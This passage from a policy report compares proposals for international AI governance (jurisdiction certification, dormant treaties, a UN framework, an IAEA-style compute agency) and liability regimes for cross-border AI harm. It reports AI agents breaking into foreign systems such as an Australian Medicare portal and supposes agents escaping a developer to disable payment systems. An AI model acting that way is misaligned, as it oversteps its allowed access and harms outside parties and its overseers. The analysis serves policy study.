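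But Brava's businesses use Cora's models, and replacing them would cost $1 billion a year, so Brava would rather leave the ban to Alba. Sanctions often have this problem, since each state hopes that others will impose them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the ban itself a condition of certification. If Brava keeps buying from Cora, it loses its own certificate, and its companies lose the $2 billion a year they earn in Alba. Brava therefore joins the ban, and Cora gives in.

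The same rule can also make the scheme fail. If Cora's models are so good that replacing them would cost Brava $5 billion a year, Brava gives up its certificate instead. Cora then faces only Alba's ban, which is too weak to change its policy. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a cascade could start if a few key markets left. In 2026, the United States and China are the countries most likely to be in Cora's position, because so many businesses elsewhere depend on their models.

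A ban on AI is also harder to enforce than a ban on aircraft. An airport can turn away a plane, but customs officers cannot tell which AI model a foreign engineer used to design an imported pump, and anyone can download published model weights. Trager and colleagues concede that controls on software need further development.

The plan's best evidence for linking standards to trade is a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had not produced their intended effects. Treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. This supports the plan, though governments may accept trade penalties mainly where they already agree on the goal.

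A total ban would be out of proportion to most incidents. Australia, for example, would not have banned all American AI over one agent reading some files. A grey list and a black list, like those used for money laundering, would allow a milder first step, such as extra checks on products from grey-listed states.

The plan also assumed that the leading states would soon have AI regulators whose work the IAIO could assess. Three years later, the US government's main testing centre still cannot stop the release of an AI model.

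### Treaties that wait for a crisis

If governments will not accept binding standards now, they could still prepare a text for when they change their minds. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties, which negotiators draft in calm times and leave dormant. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, under which countries are phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases in many refrigerators. The United States had led work on a draft years before there was enough political support to adopt it.

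A dormant text needs a fixed core, including its scope, the main duties and how to manage compliance. The rest should be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that fit the crisis. The text should also rely where possible on existing enforcement bodies. Governments would agree beforehand on "red lines", meaning kinds of AI risk they consider unacceptable. In September 2025, more than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for such lines at the UN General Assembly.

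Suppose agents escape from a developer and start disabling payment systems in several countries, and governments have already agreed that this crosses a red line. The response could then proceed at three speeds:

- Within hours, national AI safety institutes use crisis powers that domestic law activates automatically. They demand data from the developer, temporarily restrict its system and contact their foreign counterparts.
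- Within days, international bodies start procedures that they prepared under their existing mandates. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), for instance, already has arrangements for coordinating in a financial crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending these to shocks caused by AI.
- Within weeks, governments adopt the treaty's modules on loss of control and on finance, and leave the one on biological weapons for another day.

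Only the last step requires a new agreement between states, which is a strength of the proposal. The institutes are good candidates for the first step because they already test models together and have agreements with leading companies, but most would need new powers. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to limit these powers and governments to be open about using them. They also want the institutes to form cross-border teams of experts, starting among allies that already share intelligence.

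Having a finished treaty ready before an incident might save months. After Chernobyl, about four months passed between the IAEA board's decision to have the notification convention drafted and the convention's adoption. Governments could have skipped much of that time if they had already had a complete text.

But no treaty was ready, because the same board had rejected one after Three Mile Island. Governments that see no need for a duty have little reason to draft it carefully. Wilkinson and colleagues respond that drafting commits nobody, so states can take part without settling the most contentious questions. That makes drafting easier, but it postpones the hardest arguments, such as who enforces the treaty and who pays, until a crisis. Even after adoption, the Kigali Amendment took more than two years to enter into force.

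Enforcement also requires someone to decide whether an AI system has crossed a red line. As with nuclear accidents, the developer state will often have both the best evidence of a violation and the strongest reason to deny it. National laws offer little help with military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence out of its survey partly because AI laws so often exempt it, with the EU's AI Act as the clearest case. A red line for autonomous weapons would therefore have almost no national law to build on.

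Wilkinson and colleagues accept that governments might not use the text, because that would depend on political will at the time. They think binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are "decades away at best".

### The Secretary-General's framework

According to allAfrica (2026), António Guterres requested an AI Risk Management Framework at the Barbados summit in November 2026 rather than wait for a crisis. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rules.

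Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants the framework within a year and also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day, he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, and compared them to the makers of aircraft and medicines.

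The proposal is much clearer about who would set the rules, since every UN member could take part, than about how they would be enforced. Guterres wants "independent" and "credible" oversight, but the published accounts mention no body to provide it and no penalty for a state or company that breaks them. He has left these choices to the negotiators, perhaps because naming an inspectorate now would make the proposal easier for opponents to attack.

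The timetable is also ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to continue pushing for the idea. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an obvious place to discuss it, but GDN Online, reporting on the Dialogue's first meeting in July, said it was not intended to produce a treaty.

Barbados, which hosted the summit with the UN, supports common action, and France had already called for common rules within the UN. The US government opposes global AI governance in general. Many other governments have not said what they would accept and may not know until somebody writes a draft.

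### An "IAEA for AI"

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want something like the agency's checks that states are not secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons. States declare their material, inspectors verify the declarations, and the agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the most powerful AI would probably need something similar eventually.

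Inspectors would need something to count, and most proposals choose computing power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes how such an agency might come about:

- The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate the agreement.
- Signatories require their chip makers to build in reporting hardware, and those who hold the chips report how much computation they use for AI.
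- Later the hardware reports directly to the agency as well.
- The agency and the signatories agree on limits to computation, which then have legal force in each country.
- States that stay out lose access to the most advanced chips.

International monitoring is the most intrusive of the main proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes options ranging from self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement, through audits of jurisdictions, to inspections of large data centres.

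Chips are reasonable to monitor because they are physical objects made in a few factories. Counting computation also doesn't have to reveal a model's weights, so it might avoid one of China's main objections to inspections. But it measures the size of a training run, not what the resulting system does. An agent that breaks into a Medicare server uses no more computing power than one that reads the website as intended. An agency that tracked chips and computation could help enforce a limit on very large training runs, but it would have missed the intrusions of 2026.

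Trager and colleagues prefer their own plan partly because international inspectors may learn secrets. States with less advanced programmes are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire nuclear know-how. They also point out that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The great powers have no such common interest in AI, where each wants its own companies to lead.

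### A board of regulators or a board of companies

A looser option is a body like the Financial Stability Board or the Basel Committee, in which national regulators would agree on standards, apply them at home and review each other's rules. It could start quickly without a treaty, but like the Basel system, it would struggle to make the largest states comply.

The leading American AI companies have chosen a different model, also taken from financial regulation. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as self-regulatory. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares the planned authority to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American brokers, and notes that the companies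 had first wanted federal oversight.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which a federal agency supervises, writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law requires most brokers to belong. An AI authority modelled on FINRA would have far less power if companies could leave it and carry on as before.

The authority would also consist of American companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans for regulation by July 2026. All three favoured independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about Washington's role. A well-run authority could make AI safer for everyone, since it would cover many of the most capable models, but Australia would have no seat on it and no right to its findings.

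### Why Washington objects and what Beijing wants

The US government opposes global governance partly on grounds of sovereignty, as in President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also objects that many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

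Some of these objections are reasonable. A body in which every state has a vote may produce vague rules, and authoritarian governments do try to influence technical standards. But these are objections to particular institutions. The United States itself pioneered enforcing international standards by controlling access to its own market, first in aviation and then in banking. It might accept a standard if American regulators helped write it and American officials decided when to apply it. For now the administration seems to want less than that. The agreement Trump reached with AI executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times.

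China, by contrast, told the Security Council that it wants public regulation of AI companies. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussing an international institution for AI within the UN. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

The same initiative also opposes exclusive groups and barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. That is hard to reconcile with a plan in which certified states refuse to sell chips to uncertified ones. The United States already restricts such sales to China, so Beijing could easily see certification as the same policy with international approval. China appears to want a UN forum in which all states are formally equal, but it has not shown the same interest in strict checks. Its support for a UN institution therefore does not mean it would open its data centres to inspectors.

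### States without leading developers

Being heard matters more to most governments than choosing between Washington's position and Beijing's. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Guterres added that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI before.

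Mottley wants to make a "kill switch" a condition of sale, so that her government could cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. Barbados could write this into contracts without waiting for a treaty, although as a small customer, it may struggle to get such terms. A kill switch would work against a faulty product but not against an agent that broke in from abroad, because the victim would never have bought the agent.

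Taking part in setting safety standards is of limited use to a country without people who can test AI models. Guterres has proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, and participants in Barbados suggested shared regional pools of AI chips. In a new brief, the UN's scientific panel recommends that countries test systems in their own languages, since models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. If only American engineers test a standard, and only in English, they could miss such failures.

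The proposals differ in how they treat these states. The Secretary-General's framework would include them from the start, while an agreement among chip-making countries would invite them to join after the main terms were settled. Trager and colleagues take a middle position and consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while keeping a voice for others. They argue that powerful states may otherwise stay away. This risks giving the most influence over the standards to the countries with the most to gain from weak ones.

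Smaller states have some leverage. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that middle powers such as the Netherlands, Singapore and India can host talks on neutral ground, cast deciding votes and control important points in the supply chain. Barbados can vote, although it controls no such points.

### How the proposals compare

The table shows what each proposal would contain if governments adopted it.

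| Proposal | Members | Speed | Who checks | Consequence of a breach | Level of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | Willing states, perhaps a small group at first | Basic structure within six months of a summit, standards later | The IAIO audits each state's regulation | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | 4. Checks with consequences |
| Dormant treaty | States that adopt the text | Drafting before a crisis, adoption during one | Existing bodies and national institutes | Depends on the text | 1. Talks, until adoption, then 3 or 4 |
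| Secretary-General's framework | All UN members | Within a year, if governments agree | Independent oversight by an unnamed body | None specified | 3. Agreed duties, or 4 with penalties |
| IAEA-style agency | The United States, China and other chip makers first | Slow, since it needs a treaty and new hardware | Chips report to the agency | Loss of access to advanced chips | 4. Checks with consequences |
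| FSB-style board | Regulators from leading jurisdictions | Months to set up, years to apply | Peer review | Bad grades and possible limits on market access | 3. Agreed duties, or 4 for smaller states |

Trager and colleagues propose the six-month timeline and would have governments agree on the organisation's structure before its standards. The timeline looks optimistic, given that the International Civil Aviation Organization began compulsory audits of states more than half a century after governments signed its founding convention.

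The proposals with the strongest consequences depend most on the United States and China. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group and letting others join later. Something like this may be forming around the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks.

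France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call at its launch, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, so a company could keep its promises and still release a model that others consider too dangerous.

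By the Barbados summit two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. He also argued that accepting the principles should be a condition of market access. That would add the missing consequence. If the EU made it law, Google and Meta would have to accept the principles or risk losing one of their largest markets. But European businesses rely heavily on American models, and Wilkinson and colleagues found that fear of an American backlash had already helped to turn the EU away from strict regulation. Like Brava, Europe would have to decide whether it could withstand the effects of a ban.

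## Proposals for compensating victims abroad

Better safety standards would make incidents rarer, but they would not compensate the victims of those that still happen. In the example at the start, a company in state A ran an AI system on servers in state B, and the system cut a hospital in state C off from its patient records for two days. Suppose this cost the hospital $10 million. The hospital can sue the company, or the government of C can seek compensation from the government of A, but at present neither is likely to work.

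### The hospital goes to court

The hospital could sue in C, its home country. *Jurisdiction over Ubiquitous Copyright Infringements* (2026) explains that courts need some connection between a case and their territory, such as where the parties live or where somebody acted. Many countries also count damage on their territory as a connection, so a court in C would probably take the case. But if the company has no office or money in C, it can choose not to appear in court and wait to see whether the hospital can collect.

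Courts in A have clear authority over the company, but if A is the United States, the judge may decline a case that a foreign court seems better placed to hear. EU judges generally cannot do this (*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, 2025). Canadian victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI in California, alleging that it failed to warn police, and OpenAI is asking the court to decline the lawsuits on this ground. It argues that British Columbia's courts and jurors are "best suited" to the case and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days later, British Columbia's government announced its own suit in California. Its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*),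 so the company held at least one important record.

Victims can sometimes pursue a claim in another country after a court dismisses it. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, an American judge dismissed the victims' cases on condition that Union Carbide, the American parent company, accept the Indian courts' authority. The company settled in India in 1989 for $470 million, which many victims considered far too little.

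The judge must then decide which country's law applies. In the EU, the usual rule is the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the cause was elsewhere, as *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) explains. An American court might choose the law of A or C. The choice matters because some laws require proof that the company was careless and others do not. For example, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would help an injured patient more than the hospital. It also covers only products on the market, so it would help neither of them if the system was an internal test agent.

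Proving the claim is probably the hardest part. The hospital has to show that the intruder was the company's system, that it caused the loss, and usually that the company was careless, as California alleges in its suit against OpenAI. American courts can order the company to hand over logs and emails, which is a good reason to sue in A. But as Tran points out, it is hard to identify a defect in a system that is opaque and keeps changing.

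Finally, if the hospital won in C, it would need a court in A to enforce the judgment before it could collect. The *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019), a treaty from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), was meant to make this easier. HCCH lists the EU and Britain among the treaty's parties. The United States signed in 2022 but had not ratified it by July 2026, and neither China nor Australia had signed.

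Membership would not help the hospital much. For harm outside a contract, the treaty covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. Here the act took place in A or B, and losing access to records is not damage to tangible property. The judgment could qualify in other ways, for instance if the company argued the case in C without contesting the court's authority. The treaty excludes privacy and defamation, so it would be of little use to patients whose records an agent had published.

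Countries may still enforce foreign judgments under their own law. The United States does so "quite liberally", according to Letters Blogatory's *The United States Signs the Judgments Convention* (2022). New York courts enforce them "without microscopic analysis of the underlying proceeding", according to a ruling quoted in Legal 500's *Enforcement of Judgments in Civil and Commercial Matters*. But American judges refuse to enforce a judgment if the foreign court lacked proper authority over the defendant, a serious risk when the hospital was never the company's customer.

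| Step | Suing in C | Suing in A |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Probably accepts the case, but the company may stay away | Has authority over the company, but may send the case to C |
| Law | Usually that of C | That of A or C |
| Proof | Most evidence is abroad | The court can order the company to disclose it |
| Collection | Needs help from a court in A, unless the company has assets in C | The company's assets are there |

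To use invented numbers, suppose the hospital has an 80% chance of finding a court to hear its case, a 50% chance of proving the case there and a 60% chance of collecting if it wins. Its overall chance of getting any money is 24%, so a $10 million claim is worth $2.4 million on average, before legal fees.

### From Trail Smelter to AI

The government of C could instead argue that A itself broke international law. The classic precedent is a dispute over a metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The American farmers could not sue in British Columbia, where courts did not hear claims over damage to foreign land, or in Washington, where courts had no authority over the smelter.

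The two governments took over the dispute. In 1935 Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another, if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions.

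The International Court of Justice has since made the principle more general. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for mines that had killed 44 British sailors in its waters, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court described a duty to use all available means to prevent significant environmental damage to another state. This is a duty of reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, so a state that took proper precautions has not broken it even if harm occurs.

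A company's conduct does not normally count as the state's own unless the state directs or controls it. To obtain compensation for harm by a private company's AI system, C would therefore have to show all of the following:

1. The harm was serious.
2. The system caused it, and A had authority over the company or its activity.
3. A knew of the risk or should have known.
4. A failed to take precautions that a reasonable government would have taken.
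5. Those precautions would probably have prevented the harm.

The Medicare intrusion in Australia fails the first test. It is also doubtful that it meets the third, since nothing suggests that the US government knew in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents were breaking into foreign websites. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face in July, the government could hardly claim ignorance of later intrusions. The fourth test needs a benchmark, and no international rule defines how a careful government supervises an AI company. A common safety standard would provide one, even without penalties, because C could compare A's rules with it.

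It is also uncertain how far the duty covers harm to data. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only activities with physical consequences. A group of UN experts included a similar duty for cyberspace in its 2015 list of voluntary norms, and governments disagree about whether that duty is binding.

Even a strong case needs a tribunal that both states accept, and neither the United States nor China recognises the International Court of Justice's general authority. The Trail smelter arbitration went ahead because Canada agreed to it. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case in 1949 but did not pay Britain for the mine damage until the 1990s. Chernobyl caused serious harm from a known source, yet no affected state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. Several compensated their own farmers instead.

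### Nuclear operators and airlines

Governments agreed in advance on who pays for nuclear accidents because companies would not build reactors otherwise. In the 1950s, Tran writes, American firms and insurers feared unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators liable but combined private insurance with federal guarantees. The main European treaty, the Paris Convention, followed in 1960, and the Vienna Convention, open to countries worldwide, followed in 1963. Both conventions are separate from the treaties on reactor safety and accident warnings.

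WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from the nuclear transport industry, sets out the principles that nuclear liability treaties share. The plant's operator alone is liable, whether or not it was at fault, even if another firm supplied a faulty part. Victims must still prove that the accident caused their loss. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee. Normally only courts in the country of the accident can hear claims, but they must treat foreign victims equally, and the other treaty countries must enforce their judgments.

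The minimum amount for which operators are liable varies widely by treaty. The revised Paris Convention sets it at €700 million, while the original Vienna Convention sets it at only $5 million at the 1963 gold price. The revised Vienna Convention and a newer treaty that includes the United States set it at 300 million special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies, which was about $400 million at the October 2024 exchange rate.

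Thirteen of the sixteen Paris Convention countries also have a shared fund. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), the state where the plant stands contributes up to €500 million on top of the operator's €700 million, and the thirteen countries jointly contribute up to €300 million more, for a total of €1.5 billion. This would cover only a small part of the damage from a disaster like Fukushima, where the plant's operator has paid out tens of billions of dollars.

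The Paris countries agreed on these amounts in 2004, but the amounts took effect only in 2022, partly because insurers hesitated to cover environmental damage and illnesses that appear decades later. The Paris countries had 105 of the world's 442 working reactors when they ratified the revised treaty. It also covers victims in non-member countries that have no nuclear installations. A similar clause for AI would protect countries without AI developers and wouldn't require them to contribute money.

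Airlines have a different system under the Montreal Convention of 1999, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004). If an accident on an international flight kills or injures a passenger, the airline must pay for proven losses up to a threshold, even if it was not at fault. Above the threshold, it must also pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party alone caused the harm. The threshold has been 151,880 SDRs per passenger since 28 December 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). That was about $202,500 when ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) announced the change.

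If a family loses 500,000 SDRs, for example, it receives the first 151,880 regardless of fault. It also receives the other 348,120 unless the airline proves it was not at fault, so the burden of proof falls on the airline, which has the maintenance records. ICAO reviews the threshold every five years to account for inflation, and an increase takes effect unless a majority of the parties object.

| | Revised Paris Convention | Montreal Convention |
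|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant's operator and nobody else | The airline, which may then sue others |
| Is fault needed? | No | No up to 151,880 SDRs, and above that the airline must disprove it |
| Where victims sue | Normally the country of the accident | Several options, often including the passenger's home country |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Time to claim | At least 10 years, or 30 for death and injury | 2 years |
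| Who is covered | Anyone harmed in a covered country | Passengers and owners of baggage or cargo |

Both treaties reach the third level of coordination, agreed duties. Courts can also make companies pay, but neither treaty has much of a penalty for a state that neglects its duties.

The Montreal Convention would suit customers of a faulty AI product better than the hospital, which had no contract with the company. The hospital is more like someone whose house is hit by a falling aircraft. A separate 1952 treaty covers such people, but the United States never joined it. The nuclear rules protect bystanders, but they send claims to the courts of "the country of the accident", which here could mean A, B or C. An AI treaty would have to specify the court more precisely.

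### What AI could borrow

Tran takes four ideas from these and other schemes: strict liability (liability without proof of fault), channelling (directing all claims to one party), compensation funds, and sharing of large losses between countries. Tran expects effective rules to combine them but does not design an institution. Another model is the no-fault scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, which paid victims even in countries with weak courts.

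Channelling is simple when a company's own agent escapes from a test. OpenAI trained and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so it is the obvious party to pay. But suppose a developer in A sells access to a model, a firm in E builds an office assistant on it, and a customer in D gives the assistant a reckless instruction that sends it into the hospital's network. There are three candidates:

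- **The developer** can usually afford insurance and can improve the model for everyone. But it may know nothing about the office assistant, and if it alone pays, the firm in E has less reason to be careful.
- **The firm in E** chose what the assistant could do. It may also be a start-up that one large claim would bankrupt, which is Tran's main worry about channelling.
- **The customer** caused this particular intrusion, but is the hardest to find and the least likely to have $10 million.

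As a compromise based on the airline treaty, the developer could pay the hospital first and then recover a share from the other two, so the victim would not have to wait for all three to settle who was at fault. Nuclear law mostly rules out this kind of recovery because it protects suppliers.

Compensation that depends on identifying the operator fails for published weights, because the developer may have no record of who runs a copy. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any jurisdiction. In such cases, only a fund could compensate victims. The fund for oil tanker spills, financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, can compensate coastal victims even when nobody identifies the ship. AI developers or large cloud providers could pay a similar levy, though they would object to covering damage caused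 by strangers.

If governments paid instead, taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran also warns that countries could then compete to have the weakest rules. Rivalry between the United States and China makes an agreement even harder, since each may prefer to leave victims abroad uncompensated. AI also lacks the bargain behind the nuclear treaties, because AI companies have invested enormous sums without a cap on liability, though mounting lawsuits may make a cap more attractive to them.

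### Would paying victims prevent harm?

In theory, a company that has to pay for damage will spend money to avoid it. Suppose monitoring costs $4 million and would prevent the hospital's $10 million loss. The monitoring is worthwhile overall, but it would save a company that expects to pay only 24% of the loss $2.4 million, so the company won't buy it. If strict liability, a named court and compulsory insurance raised the hospital's chance of payment to 80%, monitoring would save the company $8 million, and the company would buy it.

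That holds only if victims know whom to sue. If one in three victims finds out, the saving falls to about $2.7 million, and the company stops monitoring again. Australia would probably not have known without OpenAI's email. Liability can make companies less willing to tell victims about an intrusion, because doing so invites a claim. Making companies pay more if they conceal an intrusion would reduce the temptation to hide it. The time limit for claims should start when the victim learns of the harm. The limit for airline claims, two years from arrival, would be far too strict for stolen data.

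A compensation fund also weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm. A developer that contributes 30% of the money saves only $3 million by preventing a $10 million loss, unless careless developers pay a higher rate. Insurers can charge careless developers more and refuse to cover a company that doesn't isolate its tests, but they need data on past losses, which AI incident reports do not yet provide. For the largest disasters, liability is a much weaker deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

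*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls liability for negligence and similar wrongs "America's current default governance mechanism" for the most advanced AI. Liability did not prevent the intrusions of 2026, but this is weak evidence against it, since no court had yet made a developer pay for such an intrusion and the companies may have thought the risk remote. The Trail tribunal required payment and also limited how much sulphur the smelter could release each hour, depending on the weather.
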